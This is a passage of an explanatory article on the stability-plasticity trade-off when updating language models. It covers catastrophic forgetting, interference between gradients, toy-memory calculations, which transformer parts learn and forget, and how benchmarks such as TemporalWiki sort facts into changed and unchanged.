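# The stability-plasticity trade-off in updating neural models: keeping old knowledge while learning changed facts

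## What it means to update a model without losing what it knew

The stability-plasticity trade-off is the tension in any learning system between keeping what it has learned and learning more. For a trained model, stability is how well it keeps what it knew before an update, and plasticity is how well it learns what the update should teach. The two conflict because a neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, and learning anything more means changing those numbers. This problem is decades older than language models, but they have made it a routine engineering problem. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of industrial practice, starts from the premise that companies have to keep updating the models they deploy and cannot retrain them from scratch each time.

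### Facts stored as weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation depends on fixed numbers called weights, of which even a small model has hundreds of millions. Facts are present only in that the weights together produce the right continuations, not as entries in a list. For example, after "Dante was born in", the token for Florence gets a high probability. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) counts a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence like the one about Dante, without extra training for the test.

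Developers set a model's weights by training it. The model assigns a probability to the actual next token in a piece of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is near 0 when the probability is near 1 and large when the probability is near 0. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. L is computed only from the text in the current batch, so while the model trains on football results, nothing in this rule prevents changes to a weight that helps it produce Dante's birthplace.

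A model's training text ends at a cutoff date, and its weights hold nothing from after it. The original T5, the Google model that Jang and colleagues used as their main example, learned from a web crawl of April 2019, so it cannot complete a sentence about who won the 2020 American election. Facts from before the cutoff also go out of date. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the dominant coronavirus variant, which was Delta in autumn 2021 and Omicron near the end of that year.

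Training a new model on a new web crawl would fix this, but would take roughly as much compute as the first training. Continued pretraining can take far less. It trains the finished model further on raw text, still by predicting the next token. The news collection that Jang and colleagues assembled for this purpose holds 221,779 articles, about 168 million tokens, and they estimate it at a 750th of the size of T5's original web corpus. Fine-tuning also starts from the finished weights, but uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with their answers. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (2023), a review of updating methods, contrasts older continual-learning work, which fine-tuned a model on one task after another, with continued pretraining, which trains it on mostly unlabelled text so that it acquires new knowledge. Both methods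 change the weights by the arithmetic given above.

Perplexity is a common measure of how well a model fits a body of text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a lower value means a better fit. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e to the power 1.39, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

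Perplexity is easy to compute and needs no test questions, but it measures factual knowledge poorly because it averages over many tokens, and the token that carries the fact is only one of them. Suppose a ten-token sentence ends in a name, and the model gives each token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. After an update, the probability of each of the other nine tokens rises to 3/4, while that of the name falls to 1/64. Perplexity improves slightly, to 1.96, even though the model has almost entirely lost the name.

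### Unchanged, updated and new facts

Suppose a model's training text ends in April 2024. It completes "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with Rishi Sunak, and it gives Southampton as Sunak's birthplace. In July 2024, Labour wins the general election and Keir Starmer becomes prime minister. At the end of the year, the model's owner trains it on news published since April. What should the model then answer about the prime minister and about Sunak's birthplace?

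| Kind of fact | Question | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Where was Rishi Sunak born? | Southampton | Southampton |
| Unchanged | Who was prime minister in 2023? | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |
| Updated | Who is prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| New | Which party won the election of July 2024? | No answer | Labour |

An unchanged fact has the same correct answer before and after the update. An updated fact has a different correct answer afterward, and a new fact is one for which the model had no earlier answer. Changed facts include both updated and new facts. This division follows the three aims that Jang and colleagues set for an update, which are to retain knowledge that time does not affect, revise what is outdated, and acquire what is new. They define these categories by comparing the old training text with the new. Knowledge is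 outdated where the two conflict, and new if it appears only in the new text. Their first category is somewhat narrower than "unchanged" because it includes only facts that the new text could not contradict, such as a birthplace. The fact that Charles III is king could change, but it counts as unchanged for this update because it stayed true over the months in question.

The second row of the table shows a case that is easy to overlook. Jang and colleagues class any statement with a fixed date as time-invariant, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010. So the update has to remove Sunak as the answer to one question but keep him as the answer to another that differs by two or three words.

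Updated facts are also harder to handle than new ones because the old answer is already in the weights, often reinforced by a great deal of text. The model's owner therefore wants some forgetting. *Carpe Diem* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for models updated over time, argues against treating all forgetting as failure. It also reports that numbers and dates are especially hard to replace because the training signal is too weak to displace the old value. Simply training on the old and new text shuffled together does not help either. Jang and colleagues note that the model may then settle on the outdated answer, especially when the old corpus is much larger than the new one.

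### Two extremes

The simplest way to get perfect stability is to leave the model frozen. Next year it will still give Southampton, but it will also still give Sunak as prime minister. At the other extreme, one might expect a model trained only on the new text, with no precautions, to learn the changed facts and lose the rest.

Jang and colleagues measured both. They trained a version of T5 with 737 million weights on their news collection for four passes. Then they tested it on 17,474 fill-in-the-blank sentences about time-invariant facts and 924 about updated ones, counting only exact matches as correct. The original model got 24.17% of the time-invariant sentences right and 1.62% of the updated ones. After plain continued pretraining, the scores were 12.89% and 10.17%. The trained model scored 3.77% on another 797 sentences about new facts.

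The frozen model behaves as expected. The trained model forgot a lot but learned less than the simple picture suggests. It lost nearly half of its score on facts that had not changed, and it could answer only about a tenth of the questions on facts that had. The untouched model could answer only a quarter of the time-invariant sentences, so a fall of 11 points is far more serious than it would be from a base of 90. Any measure of stability therefore has to start from what the base model (the model before the update) could do.

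The same experiments show that how much old knowledge a model loses when it learns changed facts depends on the training method. When Jang and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only some added layers, the model scored 19.59% on time-invariant facts and 12.34% on updated ones, better than plain training on both. It still scored lower on time-invariant facts than the model that had not been updated. "Trade-off" is therefore a fair word for the general tendency, and for what remains after a sensible choice of method, but one update can be worse than another at both keeping old knowledge and learning changed facts.

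### Where the dilemma comes from

The term "stability-plasticity" comes from Stephen Grossberg. *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) traces it to his 1980 paper and illustrates the problem with faces: people learn to recognise a new friend without suddenly forgetting what their family looks like. Grossberg was writing about the brain, but he asked how any learning system could do this. *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984) asks how a system can resist fluctuations that don't affect its success, yet change quickly in response to those that do. Adults' hand-eye coordination, for instance, seems fixed but adapts rapidly when an experimenter fits them with inverting prisms. Grossberg asks why memory that can change this fast for an important event doesn't change as fast for every signal that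 passes through. A single cell cannot distinguish the signals that matter, and neither can a single weight in a neural model.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen decisively demonstrated this forgetting in artificial networks in 1989. According to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), they trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network answered none of the ones correctly.

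Nothing in the second set contradicted the first, so every sum the network lost was an unchanged fact. A second experiment came closer to testing updated facts. McCloskey and Cohen modelled it on a study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, who had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually, but the network lost it abruptly, as it had lost the sums.

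McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. It is now more commonly called catastrophic forgetting, meaning a large loss of earlier performance caused by training on something else. Researchers had long known that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but the scale of the loss surprised them. The suspected cause was the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to cases it has never met, so the problem could not simply be designed out. French cites more hopeful early work by McRae and Hetherington, in which interference disappeared once the network had first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain. Pretraining has not turned out to be a general cure, however. Jang and colleagues' T5 lost nearly half its score despite vast pretraining on language, which might seem to be such a domain.

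The definition deliberately refers to performance, because a falling score shows only that the model no longer gives the answer, and the weights may still contain it. French describes tests in which a network that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting was deeper. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) counts language models among the networks that still suffer from catastrophic forgetting, but adds that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can sometimes restore the lost ability.

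Too much stability got less attention than too much plasticity. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a short opinion article that *TemporalWiki* later cited for its definitions of stability and plasticity, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) argue that researchers had been studying the two ends of one continuum as if they were separate subjects. One end is catastrophic forgetting, caused by too much plasticity, and the other is what they call entrenchment, where patterns learned early set so firmly that later ones are never learned as well. In the networks they discuss, the size of each weight change depends on the slope of an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat where a unit's output is close to 0 or 1. A unit that has settled there barely changes, even when it is completely wrong. In their simulations, adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope removed the advantage of early-learned items,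 and setting the constant back to zero restored it. They concede that an earlier study found the advantage persisted despite such a correction, and suggest that differences in the training sets might explain this. The idea of a continuum has lasted better than the proposed mechanism, which was tested in small networks and relies on a flat curve specific to their design.

Entrenchment is close to what researchers now call loss of plasticity, which *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes as earlier rounds of training harming a network's ability to adapt to anything new. Catastrophic forgetting is a different failure, in which new training harms what the network could already do.

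Continual learning, the field that took over the dilemma, studies models that receive their training material in sequence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical goal as a model that learns one thing after another and ends up behaving as if it had seen them all at once. That goal suits the addition tables, because the ones and twos don't conflict when a network trains on them together. It also suits unchanged and new facts. It is the wrong goal for an updated fact, because a model that had seen all the text at once would have met both Sunak and Starmer as the current prime minister, with Sunak perhaps more often. Grossberg described something similar in the brain, where catastrophic forgetting is good in the sense that motor settings suited to an infant's body should not survive into adulthood. The owner of a language model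 needs it to forget a few outdated answers while keeping the many others that depend on the same weights.

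## Why learning a changed fact disturbs other facts

Learning one fact doesn't necessarily disturb another that depends on the same weights. An update that raises the probability of Starmer as prime minister might leave the model's recall of Dante's birthplace unchanged, or even strengthen it slightly. The update disturbs the second fact only if it raises the loss on that fact, and for a small enough training step, a short calculation shows whether it will.

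### When two gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new text, and g_old the gradient of the loss on some old fact. A training step moves the weights, written together as θ, by −η g_new. For a small move, the old loss changes by roughly slope times distance, summed over all the weights:

L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

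The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step also lowers the old loss, so learning the new text strengthens the old fact. If it is zero, the old loss does not change, at least to this approximation. If it is negative, the old loss rises, and after enough such steps the model will no longer give the old answer.

If a model has only two weights, with g_old = (2, 1) and g_new = (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.01. The change to the first weight raises it by about 0.02, and the change to the second lowers it by about 0.01. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) split the dot product in this way for five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Typically, changes to between half and three-quarters of the weights raised the old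 loss. Changes to the rest lowered it, but not by enough to compensate.

They also tested whether the formula predicts forgetting. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and checked which questions it had answered correctly before but now got wrong. Among the questions with a negative dot product, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the largest Qwen model lost 120 correct answers in the first group and 3 in the second. The gap was wide in nearly all of the twenty comparisons, but in one it was only 32 to 28.

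The formula describes one small step, but an update can take thousands, and the gradients change along the way. The formula is also little use for facts the model has learned perfectly. The loss on such a fact is at its minimum, so its gradient and the predicted harm are both close to zero. The actual harm comes from terms the formula leaves out, which grow with the square of the distance the weights move.

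### A memory small enough to work by hand

A toy memory shows the whole effect without any approximation. Suppose that a matrix W is the entire memory. A question is a vector k of length 1, called a key, and the memory's output is the vector Wk, called a value. To make the memory return v_new at the key k2, the smallest change that works (smallest in the sum of its squared entries) is

ΔW = (v_new − W k2) k2ᵀ

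The part in brackets is the correction, meaning the gap between the output we want and the present one. Since k2 has length 1, k2ᵀk2 = 1, and the changed matrix returns W k2 + (v_new − W k2) = v_new. At any other key k1, the output shifts by

ΔW k1 = (v_new − W k2)(k2ᵀk1)

For keys of length 1, k2ᵀk1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so the shift at k1 is the correction multiplied by that cosine. The shift is zero when the keys are at right angles and nearly the whole correction when they are nearly identical.

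If every answer has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, then replacing Sunak with Starmer requires the correction v_Starmer − v_Sunak, which has length √2, or about 1.41. If the memory had returned nothing at k2, the correction would have been v_Starmer, which has length 1.

Let k2 be the key for "Who is prime minister?" and k1 the key for "Who was prime minister in 2023?", with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Both keys return Sunak until an update changes the answer for k2 to Starmer. Then k1 returns 0.4 v_Sunak + 0.6 v_Starmer, which is closer to Starmer, so the memory has lost a fact that didn't change. It would have kept the fact if the cosine had been below 0.5. It would also have kept it if k2 had returned nothing before the update, because k1 would then return v_Sunak + 0.6 v_Starmer. A fact with a different answer would survive too. For example, if the key for Dante's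 birthplace had the same overlap with k2, it would return v_Florence + 0.6 v_Starmer − 0.6 v_Sunak, which is still closest to Florence. A single write is therefore most likely to erase a fact with a similar question and the same old answer.

### Overlap in trained models

In a language model, the closest equivalent of a key is the internal vector that the network computes from the words of a question. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied the overlap between such vectors by inventing places and teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After it learned a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had known fell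 39 points from its peak. With random codes, accuracy never fell more than 4 points, however many places the model learned.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of code. Before any training, they measured how close each kind lay to the names of real cities inside the model. After training on 10,000 places of each kind, the losses followed the same order:

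| Kind of invented name | Mean cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Unlike the shift in the toy memory, the loss is not proportional to the cosine. Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with a memory of the same type, but they use it only to predict the order of the losses. In their version, a model loses a fact when the accumulated shifts exceed that fact's margin, the right answer's lead over the runner-up. Weakly held facts should therefore be lost first, and they were. In a related experiment, facts that the model had answered correctly only under some prompts lost about 21 points, while those it had known firmly lost 13. Changing the new answers from real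 countries to invented ones or codes made little difference. The loss stayed at 38 to 41 points with realistic place names as subjects and about 4 with random codes as subjects.

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between names barely predicted which other facts were damaged when one was changed. They tested four recent models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemma 4 31B, by replacing true answers with false ones, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and looking for other facts that went from right to wrong. They searched up to five links away in a graph of 432,562 Wikipedia facts, where two facts are linked if they share an entity. Across about 139,000 pairs, the correlation between name similarity and damage was only 0.05. Even where the names were least alike, 35% of the facts went from right to wrong, although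 the training data included 500 unrelated questions for each replaced fact.

The number of other facts with the same answer was a better predictor. In all four models, facts with widely shared answers flipped more often. Replacing such a fact also tended to do wider damage, though this pattern was clear in only one model. In the toy memory, replacing an answer subtracts the old value at every overlapping key, which damages the other facts that share it. This may explain the wider damage, but it does not explain why facts with widely shared answers were also damaged when the replaced fact had a rare one.

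### Updated facts against new facts

In the toy memory, an updated fact needs a correction about 1.4 times as long as a new one. The same ratio appears in the gradient of a language model's loss. With respect to the token scores, this gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. Its length is √2 if the model is certain of one wrong token, as with an updated fact, and about 1 if it spreads its probability thinly over very many tokens, as with a new fact. Learning an updated fact should therefore damage other facts somewhat more than learning a new one.

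Experiments from 2025 on older GPT models found a far larger difference. The researchers trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 simple facts and then on 1,000 others that contradicted nothing, and accuracy on the first 2,000 fell to about 93%. When they instead trained the model on both sets and then on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set, accuracy on the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions, fell to 18%. It fell to 24% after 100 contradictions and to 11% after ten. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, also lost a great deal of unrelated knowledge after training on contradictions.

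The researchers tried to limit the damage by changing only neurons that the model had used little. This kept accuracy on the old facts above 98% when the added facts were new but contradicted nothing the model had learned. It did not prevent the damage from contradictory facts. In one test with a hundred contradictions, the model learned only 6% of the new answers, yet it kept only 43% of the old facts.

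A factor of √2 cannot explain a gap this large. Suppose the disturbance to each old fact follows a bell curve, and the model loses the fact when the disturbance exceeds a fixed margin. If the model loses 7% of the facts, the margin is about 1.48 standard deviations. Disturbances √2 times as large reduce the margin to 1.04 standard deviations, and the loss rises to about 15%, far short of 80%.

Some of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because the model learned the harmless facts in the second round of training and the contradictions in the third. Ten contradictions did at least as much damage as a thousand, so how intensively the model was trained on each fact may have mattered more than the number of facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which follows a model through a series of updates, has a similar limitation. Its invented facts deliberately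 conflict with what the model knows, and the study did not control the size of each weight change.

Learning new facts can also disturb existing knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. As the model learned the new answers, its accuracy on other known facts fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

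In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Recall of the original people dropped sharply within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, even though nothing in the second set contradicted the first. Adding more new people made the drop worse. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Training a model on people who were already in its training data but whom it recalled poorly did not cause this drop, and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

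One likely reason for the collapse is that the model usually already has an answer when it is taught a new fact. As soon as it had learned about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who weren't in that data. Fine-tuning then had to replace those answers, much as it does when a fact changes. This weakens the toy memory's distinction between corrections of length 1 and √2, and it may explain why new facts did so much more harm here than in the GPT-2 experiments.

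*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a follow-up co-written by Zucchet, extends the analysis from a single write to many. Questions of the same form, such as "The hometown of [name] is", have keys with a large part in common, so every write shifts the outputs for all the old questions. The sum of a thousand corrections is 1,000 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as long (the square root of 1,000) if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The researchers made the corrections align by drawing all the new answers from one half of the possible answers, and recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed. When they subtracted the average shift from the model's scores, recall was almost perfect again, apart from a slow decline.

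The collapse could reverse during training on the new facts alone. This happens because of normalisation, a step in the network that rescales a vector to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the part of the vector that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. This helps at first, when the model's answers for the new people are wrong anyway, but once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift interferes with them and training reduces it. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, old facts came back when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes. They did not come back when the new facts were about real products, because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer and the shift therefore remained useful. Removing one direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of them.

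Corrections that push in a common direction could produce a gap as large as the one in the GPT-2 experiments. It is not known whether the contradictions in those experiments did so.

### Which parts of a transformer learn and which forget

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Their query and key weights determine which earlier tokens each token receives information from, and their value and output weights determine what information it receives. (The key weights are unrelated to the keys of the toy memory.) Feed-forward layers process each token separately. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the feed-forward layers caused the collapse, because the attention patterns in their model stayed stable throughout it and a small feed-forward network without attention reproduced it.

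Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, tested the parts of a network one at a time. They first trained a 25-million-weight transformer to memorise 196,000 random sequences and to carry out breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level. Random sequences contain no pattern to exploit, so the researchers could measure in bits how much the model had stored. They then taught it depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up, while training only one part and freezing the rest.

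The model learned the new procedure about equally well whichever of the three sets of weights was changed, with accuracies of 90% to 91%. It kept 54% of the memorised material when only the query-key weights changed, 28% when only the feed-forward weights changed, and 19% when only the value-output weights changed. The low figure for value-output was surprising because the feed-forward layers had been better at memorising new sequences, so they seemed more likely to hold the memorised material.

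To locate the stored sequences, the researchers reset one part of a trained model to random values, retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences, and measured how much of the other nine-tenths came back. With the fewest sequences to store, 42% came back after they reset the query-key weights, 35% after they reset the value-output weights, and none after they reset the feed-forward weights. Random sequences can return without further exposure only if the untouched parts still hold them, so the feed-forward layers were the main store and the attention layers mostly provided access to it. Training the value-output weights on the new procedure seems to have damaged that access. A little replay (training on some of the old material again) repaired much of the damage. With 1% of the old sequences mixed in, retention rose to 76% for value-output training, above the 56% for feed-forward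 training.

The researchers repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. They trained it to predict the output of computer programs and tested it on general-knowledge questions it had answered correctly before this training. In a separate experiment, they taught the model roughly 15,000 facts.

| Part trained | Random sequences kept after learning the search | Qwen: known facts kept after learning to run code | Qwen: new facts learned |
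|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 54% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value-output | 19% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| Feed-forward | 28% | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| All | – | 4.6% | 93.7% |

Query-key training again preserved the most knowledge, but value-output and feed-forward training swapped ranks. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks draw on stored knowledge, so training on them works like a small amount of replay, which protects access to that knowledge but cannot restore what training overwrites. The last column matters most to someone updating facts, because it shows that query-key training, though the safest, taught the model almost none of the new facts.

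These retention figures come from teaching the model a new skill. Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of new facts on old facts more directly, using 16,000 questions. When they trained only the attention layers, the model kept 93% of the known facts but learned 1% of the new ones. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94% and kept 78%, almost the same as when they trained everything. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, and the model forgot more when it learned more.

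### Capacity, overlap and the place of the update

Is the trade-off unavoidable, then? In the toy memory it is not, as long as there is room. Let c be the cosine between k1 and k2. Instead of writing along k2, one can write along u = k2 − c k1, the part of k2 at right angles to k1:

ΔW = (v_new − W k2) uᵀ / (1 − c²)

This change to W gives exactly the right output at k2 and doesn't shift the output at k1, but it is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as the smallest change that corrects k2. That is 1.25 times as large for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 times for 0.99. Plain training causes interference because it calculates the change without using k1. Some methods for editing individual facts include protection for old keys in the calculation.

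A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so this kind of protection runs out once the protected keys fill them all. But the evidence suggests that ordinary updates do damage long before the memory is full. Choosing among some 200 countries takes about 8 bits, so the answers for a million invented places amount to roughly 8 million bits. The transformer that Peng and colleagues filled with random sequences held 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion weights could hold over 5 billion bits, yet it still lost 39 points with realistic place names. When Peng and colleagues repeated their experiment with only enough sequences to fill half of the transformer's estimated capacity, the differences between its parts remained much the same.

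Updating only selected weights helps when teaching a model a skill, because the query-key weights can learn a procedure while leaving much of the stored knowledge retrievable. It helps less with facts, because the layers that learn new facts well are also the main store of old ones.

An update needs some overlap between the model's representations of different prompts. When the model learns to answer "Who is prime minister?" with "Starmer", the cosine similarity between representations spreads that answer to "Who leads the British government?", where it is correct, and to "Who was prime minister in 2023?", where it is wrong. An update that affected only one exact wording would disturb nothing else, but the model would not have learned the fact in any useful sense.

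## Sorting facts into changed and unchanged and writing the test questions

Measuring stability and plasticity takes two sets of questions, one about facts that an update should leave alone and one about facts it should teach. An owner who updates a model every month needs to sort thousands of facts each time, too many to do by hand. TemporalWiki, the benchmark that Jang and colleagues released in 2022, automates the sorting by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia and of Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit.

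### How TemporalWiki labels a fact

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). The labelling program takes each triple in the later copy, or snapshot, and looks up its subject in the earlier one. It labels the triple "changed" if the earlier snapshot lacks the subject, has the subject without that relation, or has the relation only with other objects. If the earlier snapshot already contains the identical triple, the label is "unchanged". Three invented triples show how this works:

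| Triple in the September snapshot | What the August snapshot holds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Ida Moen, place of birth, Bergen) | The same triple | Unchanged |
| (Norvik FC, head coach, Ada Brandt) | (Norvik FC, head coach, Jon Hale) | Changed |
| (Harbour Tram Museum, located in, Norvik) | Nothing about the museum | Changed |

The next step aligns the triples with Wikipedia. The model trains on the text that differs between two Wikipedia snapshots, meaning new articles and new or altered sentences in old ones. If a changed fact never appears in that text, a question about it tests something the model wasn't taught. A changed triple therefore stays only if its subject has an article in the new text and the object appears there. An unchanged triple stays if any Wikipedia article on its subject contains the object. The Brandt triple stays if the club's article gained a sentence naming her,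 and the Moen triple stays if her article mentions Bergen. The museum's triple also stays, because the museum's article is entirely new and names Norvik.

The program then drops any triple in which the subject's name contains the object's or the reverse, because the question would give away the answer. It would have dropped the museum if the name had been Norvik Tram Museum. It also drops objects longer than five words and limits any one subject to 1% of the set and any one relation or object to 5%.

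A full snapshot holds about 2.8 billion facts, most of them unchanged from the month before, so Jang and colleagues worked with a random sample. For August to September 2021, they started with 514,017 unchanged triples and 1,209,272 changed ones. Alignment cut these to 10,133 and 2,329, and the filters left 6,935 and 1,776. About one changed triple in 680 survived, and the sizes of the final sets can't be used to estimate how often facts change.

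### Where the labels go wrong

Both triples carry the same label, although Brandt replaced another coach and the museum had no earlier entry. A model that learns new facts easily but always fails to replace old answers could therefore get a respectable score on the changed set. The program detects whether the subject, the relation or only the object is missing from the earlier snapshot, which would roughly separate new facts from updated ones, but it discards this information.

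An edit to a database also need not reflect a change in the world. The tram museum may have opened in 1974 and entered Wikidata only when a volunteer added it much later. One of the published examples of a change between September and October 2021 is that *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* is a film, which was surely already known. Other examples are real changes, such as the basketball player Mario Chalmers signing for a Puerto Rican team on 27 September. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Alignment does not remove it, because a new article can be full of old facts. Finding the object in an article also does not prove that the article states the relation. "Rome" may appear because someone studied there, not because they died there.

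The program misses deletions because it only goes through the later snapshot. If volunteers remove a false claim, no question tests whether the model has stopped repeating it. If they remove Jon Hale from the club's entry, the test set has no record of the old answer, so the tester cannot tell a model that still answers "Hale" from one that answers nonsense. If they instead keep Hale in the database with an end date, the program would label his triple "unchanged", because it compares triples without their dates, and the test would count a coach who had left as a correct answer.

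The probes are also poorly worded. Each one strings together the three parts of a triple, as in "Carlo Alighiero place of death Rome", and the score is the model's perplexity on that phrase. People don't normally write like this, so perplexities are high even for facts the model may know. Jang and colleagues considered using sentence templates from an older benchmark, but over half of their facts didn't fit them. Briefly training the model on 500 other triples adapted it to the format, but the results then depended heavily on which 500 they picked.

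Human checking would catch many of these errors, but it is harder to repeat every month. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduced TimeQA, for which crowd workers verified and corrected Wikidata facts that a program had matched to Wikipedia pages.

### Other ways to build the two sets

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) extended TemporalWiki's approach from four months to the decade from 2014 to 2024, with separate sets for changed and unchanged Wikipedia content. It scores perplexity only on the proper nouns in real articles, which avoids the unnatural phrases and ignores most of the tokens that carry no facts. But this score would miss the many facts that are not proper nouns, such as a Philippine lender's growth from 520 branches to 536, one of Jang and colleagues' examples of changed text.

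Another way to sort questions is by date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces Daily Oracle, a forecasting benchmark built from six news articles a day. A language model writes two true-or-false and two multiple-choice questions about each article, such as which streaming service would carry *The First Omen* by May 2024. A model then gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, including that nobody could have answered it before the article came out. Only questions scoring at least 13 out of 14 are kept. The article's publication date places the question before or after a given model's cutoff. When Dai and colleagues put the source article in the prompt as a check, accuracy approached 90%, so most questions are answerable from their articles.

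To test an update with such questions, the owner would measure stability with those from before the old cutoff and plasticity with those from between the old and new cutoffs. The second group would consist mostly of new facts, because the outcome of a dated event seldom replaces an earlier answer. It would therefore be a weak test of whether the model can give up an outdated answer. A model that has learned nothing can also guess right half the time on true-or-false questions and a quarter of the time on questions with four options. Models often know the last stretch before their cutoff less well than earlier years, so the cutoff is not a sharp boundary, as Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*.

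Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA, a benchmark that keeps a separate answer for each year. They started from 17 million Wikidata triples and chose relations whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. They kept the most popular fifth of subjects by Wikipedia page views, so that fewer wrong answers would be due to the model having seen little about the subject in training. This left 7,167 subject-relation pairs, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. Each question includes the year, and they left out pairs with no valid answer for that year. The wrong options come mainly from neighbouring years, so a model does badly if it can identify the Hornets' coaches but not the years they coached. Sports and awards dominate the set, so it is a narrow sample of the facts a model's owner might care about.

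*TAQA*, the dataset in *Set the Clock* (2024), has the most useful form of answer key. Each answer a to a question q has a start time and an end time, and A(q, t) is the set of answers that are valid at time t. If t₀ is the date where the base model's training text ends and t₁ is the date where the update's text ends, comparing A(q, t₀) with A(q, t₁) gives the labels that TemporalWiki lacks:

| Valid answers at t₀ | Valid answers at t₁ | Kind of fact |
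|---|---|---|
| Some | The same | Unchanged |
| Some | Different | Updated |
| None | Some | New |
| Some | None | Withdrawn |

With this key, the tram museum's 1974 opening counts as unchanged, no matter when a volunteer added it. Hale stops being the correct answer when Brandt becomes the correct one, so the fact about the coach counts as updated. When a question has several correct answers at the same time, such as a person's siblings, the tester has to compare the answers one by one, because a new sibling does not replace the others.

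### Dated and undated questions

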